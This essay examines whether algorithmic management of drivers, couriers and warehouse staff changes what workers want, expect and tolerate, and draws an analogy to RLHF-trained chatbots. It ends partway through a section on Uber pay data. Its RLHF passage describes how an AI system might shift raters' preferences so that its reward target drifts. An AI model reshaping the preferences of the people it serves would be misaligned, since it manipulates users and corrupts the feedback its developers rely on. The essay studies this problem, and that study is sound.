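# How AI systems reshape the preferences of the people they are meant to serve

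## What would count as an AI system changing what people want?

An induced preference shift is a change in a person's preferences that would not have happened without some system the person interacts with. This matters for AI because developers often build AI systems to satisfy human preferences. A recommender learns from what people click, and a chatbot learns from which answers people rate highly. A system's alignment target is whatever developers train or design it to satisfy. The usual methods treat that target as something people already have and the system has to discover. But if interacting with the system changes what people prefer, it also changes the target.

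Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022. Software has been assigning jobs to drivers, couriers and warehouse staff for longer, often setting their pay and keeping scores on them too. Field studies can partly answer whether these workers now want, expect and tolerate different things, but the answer also depends on what those three words mean.

### Software in the manager's role

Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic management. The term comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, where it refers to algorithms that take over managerial functions, together with the institutional devices that support them in practice. The devices belong in the definition because the algorithms rely on them. Without passengers' star ratings, for example, the software would have little to judge drivers by.

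The team interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read 128 driver forum posts and 132 company blog posts. Software matched each ride request to a driver, usually a nearby one, who had about 15 seconds to accept. A map in the app shaded the areas where prices had surged, to draw drivers towards them. The companies also tracked each driver's average passenger rating and acceptance rate (the share of offered rides the driver took). Drivers with low figures could lose access to the app, which the companies call deactivation.

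In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) gave the field its standard vocabulary. They reviewed research from several disciplines and sorted it using a scheme that Richard Edwards devised in 1979 for older workplaces. In this scheme, directing means specifying what work needs doing, in what order and by when. Evaluating means reviewing workers to correct mistakes and find those who fall short. Disciplining means rewarding and punishing workers so that they comply. These functions overlap in practice. The review describes a large warehouse business where a handheld scanner program recorded lateness and searches of the wrong bin, used the record to score each worker, and alerted a manager to redirect anyone whose score stayed low.

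In 2015, Lee and colleagues already mentioned algorithmic management of warehouse workers, baristas and parcel deliverers, and it has since spread to offices. For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of the managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

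Those numbers are a poor measure of how many people work the way an Uber driver does. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of fifteen kinds of tool, and its definition includes software that only collects data about workers. Surveys of workers give lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 70,316 workers across all EU member states in 2024 and 2025 (*The Algorithmic Workplace*, Social Europe). Its report *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that 24% of EU workers get their schedules from an algorithmic system and 21% get their tasks from one. Algorithmic evaluation is most common among clerical workers. Only 2% of workers are subject to strong forms of every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management that the researchers distinguished.

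Ride-hailing also leaves unusually little to human managers. The review article *Algorithmic Management* reports that most systems elsewhere rely on a manager who steps in when the software prompts them to, and that research outside the platforms has mostly studied warehouses. Findings about drivers therefore describe management that is more automated than usual.

### Whom the software serves

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf a system is supposed to act. The companies' own words imply that the driver is the principal. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of driver forums and interviews, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) found that Uber calls its drivers "driver-partners" and that its contract with British drivers called them customers. This would make the app a service that drivers use to find passengers.

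Uber argued in court that its London subsidiary was only a booking agent for drivers, who contracted directly with passengers. The UK Supreme Court, in *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), found no factual basis for that and held unanimously that the drivers were workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave. The judgment rested on five findings about control. Uber set the fares and imposed the contract terms. It logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined or cancelled too many requests, and eventually cut ties with those whose ratings stayed low. It also kept drivers from building relationships with passengers beyond the ride. The dispute was about employment law, but the same findings point to Uber as the main principal, because an agent working mainly for drivers would not set their fares or lock them out for turning down work.

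Managers and customers also benefit from these systems. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their own decisions. Uber did not show drivers the destination until they had accepted the ride, a feature that drivers dislike but passengers gain from. Rosenblat and Stark note that it can stop drivers from refusing people because of where they are going, and that it can also depress drivers' pay. Workers get some benefit too. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of drivers agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. Workers are partly principals, roughly to the extent that their interests coincide with the firm's.

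An AI assistant is there to help the person typing, but it usually serves others as well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users. Claude is to trust them in roughly that order, though users keep some protections that operators cannot override. A shopper who talks to a retailer's assistant is therefore in something like a courier's position, because a firm has configured the assistant and the shopper sees only what it offers.

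The second similarity matters more for preference change. In both settings, software makes an offer and records the response, and the developers or the software itself can use that record to adjust later offers. The same people repeat this loop hundreds of times. In the workplace setting, researchers can already study how months or years of it affect them.

The analogy is weak in other respects. Management software is not designed to satisfy workers, whereas assistants are usually designed to satisfy users. Platforms can influence workers through pay and the threat of deactivation, while an assistant relies mostly on words. A courier who needs to pay rent cannot close the app as easily as a user can close a chat. The OECD also points out that many management tools involve no AI. The evidence from work is therefore better support for the claim that repeated dealings with such a system can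 change people than for any estimate of how much a chatbot would change them.

### Wants, expectations and tolerance

The word "preference" can refer to wants, expectations or tolerance, which can change separately. A want here is what a person would choose if the options and the information stayed fixed. An expectation is what a person believes is normal or likely, and people feel gains and losses relative to it. Tolerance is the worst terms a person will accept before refusing, complaining or leaving.

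To detect a changed want, a researcher can show the same person the same list of jobs on two dates, with pay, distance and destination stated, and see whether the choice differs. To measure expectations, the researcher must ask in advance what the person thinks the next offer will pay and what a normal offer pays. Asking afterwards whether the real offer felt good or bad shows whether the person judges offers by that norm.

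Refusals, complaints and resignations are crude measures of tolerance. A finer measure is the lowest pay a person would accept for a given job, which economists call the reservation wage. People may overstate it if they think they are bargaining. One remedy is to have them name their minimum first and then draw the actual wage at random. If the wage drawn is at least their minimum, they do the job for that wage. Otherwise they don't get the job, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

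Platforms hold an enormous record of what people accept, but it is poor evidence of what they want. The drivers whom Rosenblat and Stark studied had to accept a ride before seeing the fare or the destination. In Savannah, Georgia, in September 2015, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the rest, which left the driver at most $3.20 before petrol and other costs. Since drivers couldn't see the fare in advance, accepting such a trip didn't show that they preferred $3.20 to waiting for something better. Drivers also typically had to accept 90% of requests to qualify for a guaranteed hourly rate, so they might have accepted a ride only to keep the guarantee.

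What people do also depends on what they believe. One driver told Lee and colleagues about going as far as 17 miles for a pickup, because so few cars were out that the driver really was the closest. Another turned down a pickup more than ten minutes away after seeing three nearer cars on the map and concluding that the system had made a mistake. The two could dislike long pickups equally and have acted differently only because they believed different things about the request.

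Suppose a courier delivers meals by bicycle for an app that shows her the fee before she accepts a job. In her first month she refuses every job under £5. Six months later she accepts one at £4. The app logs a £1 drop in the lowest fee she will accept. At least four different histories would produce that entry.

Her wants may have changed. Perhaps she has come to enjoy short runs through the town centre, or to care about a high acceptance rate for its own sake. If she were shown a menu from her first month again, with the same information, she would now take a £4 job that she turned down then. Alternatively, only her expectations may have dropped. After months of £4 offers, she regards £4 as the going rate and no longer finds it insulting. But if she knew that a £5 job was certain to follow in ten minutes, she would wait for it, just as she would have at the start.

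Or she may have fewer alternatives, because a rival app has left town or her evening shifts at a café have ended. She still thinks £4 is poor pay but takes it because she would otherwise earn nothing. (If she stopped wanting better jobs because she could not get them, philosophers would call the result an adaptive preference.) Finally, she may know the work better. She has learned that the £4 job from the noodle bar takes eight minutes, which works out at £30 an hour, while the £5 job from the retail park takes twenty minutes, or £15 an hour. In that case, she may even have raised her standards for hourly pay.

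The courier's wants changed in only the first of these four histories, and the log does not show which history occurred. It also does not show that the app was responsible. The app could have contributed to any of the four, for instance by cutting fees across the town until £4 looked normal or a rival gave up. But a courier who took orders by phone from a human dispatcher might also have come down to £4 over the same six months. To attribute the change to the app, a researcher needs a no-system baseline, an estimate of how her preferences would have developed if the system had not acted. Whether the app manipulated her is a separate question, since definitions of manipulation differ on whether intent and harm are necessary.

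### How human judgements become an alignment target

Developers of chatbots face the courier problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters, who are usually paid, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these picks to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the standard form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the raters'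 actual picks. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also describes a popular simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the compared pairs, so people's choices are still the target.

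The formula includes the prompt and the two answers, but not the date or the rater's earlier experiences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, treats human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next. Better models of the raters can help with that, but they help much less if the system itself has changed people's preferences, because a larger and cleaner sample would only measure the changed preferences more exactly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers can also repeat the cycle to improve both models, collecting new judgements on the updated chatbot and using them to refine the reward model. But if using chatbots had changed what raters liked between rounds, the new round would build that change into the target. A rising score could then mean either that the chatbot had got better at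 giving people what they wanted or that people had come to prefer the kind of answers it gave. Similarly, pay software trained to win acceptances would count the courier's £4 job as a success whichever of the four histories was true.

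## Do workers come to want what the algorithm rewards?

In one of the four histories behind the courier's £4 job, she had come to care about a high acceptance rate for its own sake. Sociologists noticed something similar long before apps. Michael Burawoy studied an American factory in the 1970s while working there as a machine operator, and in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he tried to explain why he and the other operators worked so hard when nobody was forcing them to. Much of the research on algorithmic management borrows his explanation.

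### Burawoy's quota game

The factory paid by the piece, and operators who produced more than 100% of the set rate for a job earned a bonus. They turned this into a game they called "making out". *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026) describes how each operator chose a personal target, which varied with the job and the machine. Some were content with 125%, while others were in a bad mood unless they reached 140%, the ceiling everyone on the shop floor recognised. Even the foremen helped operators to make out.

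Burawoy argues that a target that is hard but reachable makes factory work less dull. Hitting it gives operators a sense of achievement on top of the bonus. As they chase it, they think about the next job and the next machine, and less about what the firm gains from their effort. Playing this game also commits them to its rules, because they can't try to win while disputing what counts as winning. In his account, the firm gets more output from people who supply the effort willingly. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) quotes Burawoy's admission that he found himself "spontaneously cooperating with management" in a game that he knew was furthering his own exploitation. He added that the extra money could not explain his devotion to hard work.

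Burawoy called this willing cooperation consent, which is not quite the same as a want. An operator might chase 125% because he had come to value high output, or because counting pieces was the least boring way to get through a shift. Burawoy's account of his own absorption fits the first explanation better, since he says neither pressure nor pay accounted for it. But what the operators did as a group fits the second. They punished colleagues who went over 140% and held back output when they thought a rate was unreasonable. People who had adopted the firm's goal would have had little reason to do either.

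### Two games among ride-hailing drivers

Cameron (2022), in *"Making Out" While Driving*, studied work games in ride-hailing, where there are no foremen and hardly any colleagues. Over four years she spent 160 hours observing as a driver, took 112 rides as a passenger and interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities. She interviewed 44 of them again 18 to 24 months later, and most of those a third time. (The paper gives a total of 136 interviews, but its counts for the three rounds add up to 143.) Burawoy had learned his game from an experienced coworker. Most of Cameron's drivers didn't know any other drivers, so they had to make up their own games, and she found two.

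In what Cameron calls the relational game, drivers try to give passengers a good ride and use the app's star rating to keep score. One driver carried three phone chargers, two blankets, water, an umbrella and gum. Others decorated their cars or picked music that would start a conversation. Every driver in the study knew their own rating to two decimal places. The company required only a rating in the mid-4s, but one driver spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9 for fun. Drivers who played this game did not report earning more in tips than those who didn't. They tended to trust the app about when and where to drive, and one said he accepted 98% or 99% of the rides it offered.

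Drivers who played the efficiency game tried to make the most money in the least time. They kept conversation short and refused errands. One would not stop at a McDonald's drive-through because he reckoned that waiting there paid 17 cents a minute. The app's record of earnings left out fuel, waiting time and wear on the car, so drivers kept their own accounts in spreadsheets and ledgers. They also distrusted the app's surge-price alerts. One driver, three rides short of a bonus, was convinced that the company had programmed the app to give him long trips so that he would miss the bonus.

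Relational players generally saw the company as a partner, while efficiency players saw it as an opponent. Cameron links this difference to feedback. The app confirmed every win in the relational game, but efficiency players could never tell whether they were getting the best rides available. She does not claim that either game causes either attitude, and she found no link between the game people played and their work history or dependence on the income.

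The drivers' attitudes were also less settled than the two labels suggest. Cameron writes that most drivers mainly played one game, but she quotes at least three drivers as examples of both. The woman who had covered her car in unicorn decals praised the freedom of the job, but she also called the ratings unfair and said she would rather have cash than badges.

Another driver described himself as the company's partner in his first interview. Before the second, the platform temporarily banned him over a customer complaint that Cameron considered dubious. He was bitter even after the company let him back, said he "had finally realized what type of situation he was in", and soon left. His enthusiasm seems to have depended on a belief about how the company would treat him, and he lost it when he stopped believing that. If he had come to want good ratings for their own sake, one bad decision by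 the company would have been less likely to end his enthusiasm.

### How small choices produce consent

In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Cameron says a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. She sees each interaction as able to produce consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with rules. Drivers make small but real choices in these interactions, such as whether to take a ride or stay out for another ten minutes.

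Suppose a driver follows the app's advice. She takes the ride it offers, heads for the area shaded on its map, and keeps driving when she gets a message that ten more minutes would match yesterday's earnings. She could have refused each time, so she feels that she chose how to spend the evening. If she earns well, the advice looks sound and she follows it again, but if she earns little, she can blame a quiet night rather than the advice.

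Another driver tries to outwit the app. He switches it off and on, moves to a busier district, or turns down several rides in a row, hoping to push up the surge price. When a better fare arrives, he credits his own skill, and when none does, he tries another tactic. He trusts the company much less than she does, but both are still online at the end of the evening, and keeping drivers online is one of the company's main aims.

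Both keep trying partly because they can't tell which fares would have come anyway, so the next choice might always be the one that pays off. Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) found that ride-hailing drivers describe their variable pay as gambling.

None of this requires anyone's wants to change. Both drivers could still want what they wanted on their first day, which is money and some say in how they earn it. The theory is also hard to test. If following the app and trying to beat it both count as consent, almost nothing a working driver does would be evidence against consent. Quitting or striking would be, but a study of current drivers will mostly miss those who quit.

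Cameron calls this kind of work a "good bad" job, meaning that people find it attractive and meaningful in ways that mask its structural problems. She says that most people who do app-based work enjoy it, or at least think it is better than their alternatives. Someone who enjoys driving may have acquired a taste for it, but a driver can also prefer it just because the alternatives are worse. One driver in her earlier study, an immigrant from Southeast Asia, called the work "very comfortable" after lower-paid jobs as a catering waiter and an overnight petrol-station attendant. He would presumably have ranked those jobs the same way before he used the app. Abernethy (2025), who interviewed current and former Uber drivers and delivery workers in Ontario, discusses the perception of gig work as the "least worst option". People who see it that way are tolerating the job and need not have come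 to want anything new.

### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse workers have a supervisor as well as software, and the penalties are more explicit. Cheon and Erickson studied Amazon's warehouses through two years of ethnography, mostly online because they had no direct access to the buildings. Cheon followed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 members, each from a different site, across 12 US states.

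Amazon's tracking system calculates each worker's rate, the number of items handled per hour. Members of these communities say a newly hired picker, who fetches items for orders, has to handle a little over 200 an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. Workers who miss the required rate can lose their jobs. The system also records any gap of more than a few minutes between scans as "time off task", which the worker has to explain to a manager.

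Workers respond with what they call tricks. A picker whose items are too far apart can log out for fiveminutes so that the system gives the route to someone else. One worker prints copies of the barcodes for shelves and items and scans them all in one spot instead of walking to each shelf. Another, with ten copies of the same book to put away, does all ten sets of scans in a row and then shelves the books in one pile, which makes him look very fast. Others bring up a menu screen before going to the toilet, because time spent on that screen doesn't count against them.

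Cheon and Erickson sort the tricks by how far the worker accepts the game. Most are "active consenting-resistance", in which workers fool the software to score well on its own measure. In "passive consenting-resistance", they break a rule unnoticed, for instance by sitting on a case of bottled water while keeping their rate up. In "non-consenting resistance", they refuse to play at all. Some clock in from elsewhere with a false GPS location, and some hide in the toilets.

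The active and passive kinds have "consent" in their names because Cheon and Erickson adopt Burawoy's view that playing a game means accepting its rules. Accepting the rules is little evidence of what the workers want. The woman who prints the barcodes said she uses tricks because she is worried about her rate, and anyone whose job depends on a number has good reason to worry about it. Another worker said that even 99.6% of the required rate counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. Neither described a high rate as worth having for itself. Many of the workers wanted Amazon, above all, to treat them as people instead of numbers.

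The tricks also serve the firm less reliably than Burawoy's game, in which operators made more parts. A picker who logs out to avoid a slow route improves her own figures, but someone else still has to walk the route, so the warehouse gains nothing. Cheon and Erickson argue that the tricks are largely in line with management's interest in high productivity, which may be true of many of the others.

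Some of the satisfaction comes from more than staying out of trouble. Cheon and Erickson write that the man with the ten books explained his trick proudly. But he was proud of beating the system's measure of speed, which is almost the opposite of caring about speed.

### What happens to the workarounds

Companies can also respond to the tricks. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) held 37 interviews between July 2023 and April 2024 with 17 managers. The managers had worked for a total of ten food and grocery delivery platforms, in jobs ranging from machine learning to public affairs. The paper divides the companies' reactions into three stages. Managers first notice something unusual, often because the data deviate from what they expect. They then decide what the deviation means, and finally they act, for example by adjusting the algorithm.

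Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers become "unwitting contributors to their own control". When a courier finds a workaround, the company learns where its system is weak and later closes the gap, which leaves the next courier with less freedom.

Couriers have used fake GPS locations to avoid penalties for working outside their assigned zones. If a platform found a way to detect this, couriers who still wanted to roam would stay where the app put them, and the company's records would show better compliance even though nobody's wants had changed. Similarly, Cameron's drivers could once get the app to match them with a passenger already sitting in the car, but later found that they couldn't. As a company blocks more of these workarounds, its data will look more like consent, because workers have fewer ways to show that they want something else.

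The managers' accounts probably make the platforms look more effective than they are. Managers can describe only the tricks they noticed, and Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that tricks that leave no deviation in the data may go unnoticed. Also, only 9 of the 73 people who accepted the researchers' LinkedIn invitation agreed to an interview. The researchers found the other 8 interviewees through personal contacts and referrals.

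### Open resistance and lasting hostility

Couriers still strike, which they would have little reason to do if work games reliably produced consent. Dasgupta and colleagues list protests documented in earlier research, including mass log-offs, protest rides and couriers' refusals to deliver food they have already collected. They also cite Mayberry and colleagues on workers who are frustrated with the system but do nothing about it, often because they depend on the income and fear sanctions. Those workers would look compliant in a platform's data.

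Workers can be polite to customers without having come to want what the algorithm rewards. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) describes how service workers used to take covert revenge on customers, such as the amusement-park staff who yanked a passenger's seat belt so tight that he doubled over. Platform workers have less opportunity for this, because the app monitors them in real time and customers' ratings affect their future work. A driver who gives a five-star ride may be friendly or may just be careful.

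Many of Cameron's efficiency players were openly hostile, and some had been for a long time. One compared the company to a pimp. Another said that the gig economy had no future and that his aims differed from the company's. They kept driving anyway, which shows that people can work for a reward for years without coming to approve of the system that sets it.

Minotakis argues that consent is more precarious under algorithms than in Burawoy's factory because the rules are hidden. Burawoy's operators knew the rate for each job. A courier has to guess where to wait and how many offers to decline, and a sudden change in pay can make those guesses useless. Cameron cites related evidence from a 2020 study by Ranganathan and Benson, in which seamstresses were more likely to embrace electronic counters that recorded their output accurately. Workers on more complex garments, who could not trust the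 count, did not respond this way. People may need to trust a score before they adopt it as a goal, which would help explain why the relational players were happier than the efficiency players.

The warehouse study found little collective action, but that is weak evidence that the workers were content. Cheon and Erickson suggest that tracking workers individually may lead them to resist individually, and that Amazon's efforts to thwart unions and strikes may also explain the lack of collective action. Ride-hailing drivers can leave more easily, and many do. Cameron cites estimates that annual turnover is 40% to 70% and that most drivers last less than six months. The drivers in her sample had been working for fourteen months on average when she first spoke to them, so those who disliked the job most had probably already left.

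### Old wants and new ones

Most of these findings show people satisfying wants they already had. Efficiency players want money for their time. Warehouse workers want to keep their jobs, rest their legs and go to the toilet. The software has changed how they pursue these wants, and they have become very good at working within its rules, but there is no sign that, given the same options and information, they would choose differently than they did before.

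The drivers who call themselves partners are a less obvious case, because they seem to have adopted the company's view of the job. But the platform economy attracts workers with stories of entrepreneurship that American culture already idolises (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, *Selling the self*, 2025). Someone who takes up driving to be his own boss probably wanted that before he signed up.

Burawoy had presumably never cared about a piece-rate target before he took the job, so his absorption in the game looks more like a new want. Older research on factories suggests another explanation. The sociologist Donald Roy described machine operators who broke up the day by stealing a banana from a colleague's lunch box and shouting "banana time!" Their game did nothing for the firm's output. Bored workers will apparently make a game out of whatever is available, and at Burawoy's factory the pay system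 gave them output targets. On this view, the workers already wanted a game and the pay system determined what they spent their effort on, which may be all that a firm needs.

The desire for a near-perfect rating is the best candidate for a new want, since nobody could have had it before ratings existed. Drivers spent time and money on raising their ratings, although Cameron says that going from 4.8 to 4.9 brought no concrete benefit. One driver who returned to the app after almost a year away was as committed to a near-perfect rating as before.

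Two things count against this reading. Cameron mentions elsewhere in the paper that doing well in the relational game could earn rewards such as priority for airport rides, so a high rating may have had practical value. Drivers may also have cared about the rating because they already took pride in good service or wanted people to like them. One woman reread her passengers' compliments because they made her feel good and want to do better, and a handwritten thank-you card might have had the same effect.

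An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. A platform could hide ratings from some randomly chosen drivers, assure them that ratings no longer affected their work, and see whether they still handed out water and phone chargers. Those who carried on would have wanted happy passengers all along. If others stopped, then started again when the ratings returned, that would be good evidence that they had come to want the score itself.

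## Do pay algorithms change what workers expect and accept?

People want more pay before they ever open an app, unlike the near-perfect rating that drivers may have learned to want. But an app could change how much pay a worker thinks is normal, and therefore the lowest amount she will accept. This was one of the four possible histories behind the courier's £4 job.

### How offers can reveal a worker's minimum

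A platform that prices each job separately can use each reply to estimate what pay a worker will accept. Suppose it offers a courier similar jobs at £5, £4.50 and £4, and she refuses only the last. Her minimum for that kind of job is probably between £4 and £4.50. She might have refused for another reason, such as rain, but over hundreds of offers the software can estimate how likely she is to accept at each price.

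*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns gig workers' preferences and uses them to compute the most profitable offers. In simulations based on real ride-hailing data, the algorithm improved the platform's results by 8% when workers had weak preferences about location and by 20% when they had strong ones.

Frydrych (2026), in *Worker Utility as Hysteresis*, modelled 36,891 shift offers on a Polish gig platform, where workers had taken 84% of the shifts, and found large possible savings on wages. According to the model, the platform could have cut pay on 74% of the shifts, typically by about 31%, and still had at least an 80% chance of filling each one. If it had also raised pay slightly on most of the others, its wage bill would have fallen by 21% and it would have filled more shifts overall. However, the model may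 underestimate how many workers a pay cut would put off, because the platform's staff sometimes raised pay on shifts that workers had already rejected, which linked high pay with unattractive shifts in the data.

Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for the practice of paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, demand and supply. The definition also covers how firms allocate jobs, since a driver who gets fewer jobs earns less per hour. The name comes from price discrimination, where a shop charges each customer the most they will pay. The equivalent for wages is to offer each worker the least they will accept. Dubal says only that firms "perhaps" go that far, and outsiders can't easily check.

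Some workers are sure that pay algorithms change what they expect and accept. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay* collects workers' accounts for the TUC, the British trade union federation, which is campaigning to end dynamic pay. A food courier in the Midlands told the TUC that "if you keep accepting £3…it will always come to you with £3". He may be right, but he also believes that the app sends each order to 20 or more drivers and gives it to whoever accepts first. If so, he could be seeing £3 offers because someone nearby will always take £3, regardless of what he has accepted before.

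### When recent pay becomes the benchmark

So far, the software has only found the lowest pay the worker was already willing to accept. But the offers she accepts become her recent earnings, and she may judge the next offer against those. Economists call this reference dependence, and they usually assume that a shortfall from the benchmark hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

Sinchaisri, in *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, a working paper on delivery bonuses, uses a standard version of the idea. Leaving aside effort and other costs, the value of a worker's pay is

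u = Y − λ × max(r − Y, 0)

where Y is the pay, r is the benchmark and λ measures how much the worker minds falling short. If the pay meets the benchmark, the last term is zero and the value is simply the pay. Below the benchmark, each missing pound costs her that pound plus λ pounds' worth of disappointment. The benchmark rises and falls with recent earnings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 1 and a job must be worth at least £3.50 to the courier to make up for her time, effort and the wear on her bicycle. In her first month the usual fee is £6.50, so that is her benchmark. A £5 job falls £1.50 short, so it is worth £5 − £1.50 = £3.50, just enough for her to accept. She refuses any lower fee. If the app cut the fee overnight to £4, the job would be worth only £4 − £2.50 = £1.50, and she would turn it down.

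Suppose the app cuts the fee by 10p a week instead, and each week her benchmark moves halfway towards the latest fee. In the first week she gets £6.40, which is 10p below her benchmark. Her benchmark then drops to £6.45, so the next week's £6.30 is 15p below it. The gap never reaches 20p, because her benchmark soon falls almost as fast as the fee. After 25 weeks the fee is £4 and her benchmark is just under £4.20. The job is worth just over £3.80 to her, so she takes it.

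Her wants haven't changed, since she would still choose £5 over £4 and still values her time and effort at £3.50. But her benchmark has fallen, and the lowest fee she will accept has fallen with it, from £5 to about £3.85. Cutting fees slowly can remove the extra pay she held out for because she remembered better fees. However slowly the app does this, it can't get her to accept less than £3.50, because the job wouldn't be worth doing even if she felt no disappointment.

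If her benchmark follows every fee the app shows her, including those she refuses, she accepts the overnight cut too, after three weeks of refusals. If it follows only what she earns, it stays at £6.50 while she refuses £4 jobs, so she keeps refusing them.

Frydrych explains the effect of past pay differently, by giving each worker two thresholds. A worker might need £5 to start taking a certain kind of shift, keep taking it until the pay drops below £4, and then stay away until it is back at £5. The speed of a cut makes no difference in this account, so she stops if pay drops to £3.90, whether the drop takes one night or six months. A platform could test the two accounts against each other by cutting pay at different speeds in randomly chosen towns. Frydrych's data cannot distinguish them because they do not follow individual workers over time, and Frydrych says a causal test of the theory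 would need a randomised experiment.

### The dispute over income targets

Most of the evidence on benchmarks comes from taxi drivers who choose their own hours. A driver who aims for a certain sum each day, and hates to miss it, will go home early on good days and stay out late on bad ones. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite for temporary changes in pay, because it makes sense to work more when hourly pay is high. In 1997 Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler found that New York cab drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour, as income targeting predicts.

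Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, estimated the daily income targets of New York taxi drivers and found that they varied widely from day to day. Most shifts ended before the driver reached the target, so reaching it can't have been the usual reason for stopping. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the opportunity.

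Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's earnings by the hours worked. If they mistake an hour of errands for an hour of work, the day looks both longer and worse paid than it was. This problem, which economists call division bias, makes people appear to work longest when their hourly pay is lowest, even if nobody has an earnings target.

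*Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026) studies mostly homeless people in Stockholm who sell a monthly paper and set their own hours. Their ordinary sales records seemed to show strong income targeting. Much of that pattern disappeared when the researchers used the weather to isolate changes in earnings, although they treat this as a rough check. Sellers also tended to work more, not less, the day after a good day.

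The team then ran an experiment, using coin flips to choose 56 of 109 sellers to receive a bonus. These sellers earned 10 kronor on top of the usual 40 for each copy of one issue they sold by mobile payment. The others got the bonus on the next issue. A seller who wanted only to reach the usual monthly income could have sold 20% fewer copies. Instead, the bonus raised sales by an estimated 21%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because leaving out the largest seller halves the estimate and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the estimate stayed positive whichever seller the researchers left out, which is hard to reconcile with sellers working to a strict income target.

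Other field evidence is mixed. Ekman and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, by Angrist and others, Uber drivers worked more when they kept a larger share of fares. In the other, by Fehr and Goette, better-paid Swiss bicycle messengers worked more but put in less effort per hour. Fehr and Goette thought reference dependence best explained their results. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* also supports income targeting, based on the money Singapore drivers unexpectedly lose when passengers cancel or don't show up.

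Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They found that cab drivers work less after earning more, but that money earned late in a shift has a much stronger effect than money earned earlier. They suggest that a driver's earnings target adjusts, with a delay, when earnings differ from what the driver expected, so a driver who had a very good morning has got used to it by the evening.

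A fixed daily target therefore looks doubtful as a general rule, while a benchmark that follows recent earnings has better support. The argument about the slow pay cut depends only on the moving benchmark. But evidence on how drivers adjust within a shift and when they stop for the day may not show how they adjust over six months or whether they accept low fares. The evidence on targets is also mostly indirect. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) notes that earlier studies inferred drivers' targets from their behaviour without measuring them.

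### What a bonus does to the following week

If workers get used to recent pay, an ordinary week should disappoint them after a generous one. In July and August 2025, Sinchaisri tested whether the order of bonuses matters on a food delivery platform in 30 regions of Thailand outside Bangkok. There were four types of bonus, because each rewarded either hours online or completed orders, and riders had to meet the requirement either on a single day or across several. Each month began with a week without regional bonuses. In each of the next two weeks, every region had one of the four types or none.

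In the last experimental week of July, for example, six regions offered the multi-day bonus for orders. The week before, three had offered a daily bonus for hours and the other three a multi-day bonus for hours. If riders responded differently in the two sets of regions, the previous week's bonus could be the reason.

Sinchaisri reports that riders responded differently to the same bonus depending on the one before it, but the draft gives no figures for the size of the difference and doesn't establish that expectations caused it. In Sinchaisri's model, a well-paid week raises the benchmark riders use to judge the next bonus, which makes that bonus less attractive. But working one week also builds a routine that makes riders more likely to work the next. Riders may also have learned where and when orders come in. If the benchmark effect were the strongest, a platform would have a reason to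 avoid paying so well that workers came to expect it.

### Uber's switch to dynamic pricing

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of variable pay in Britain. It covers more than 1.5 million trips that 258 UK Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The figures come from Uber's own records, which the drivers obtained through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, using their right under UK law to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them.

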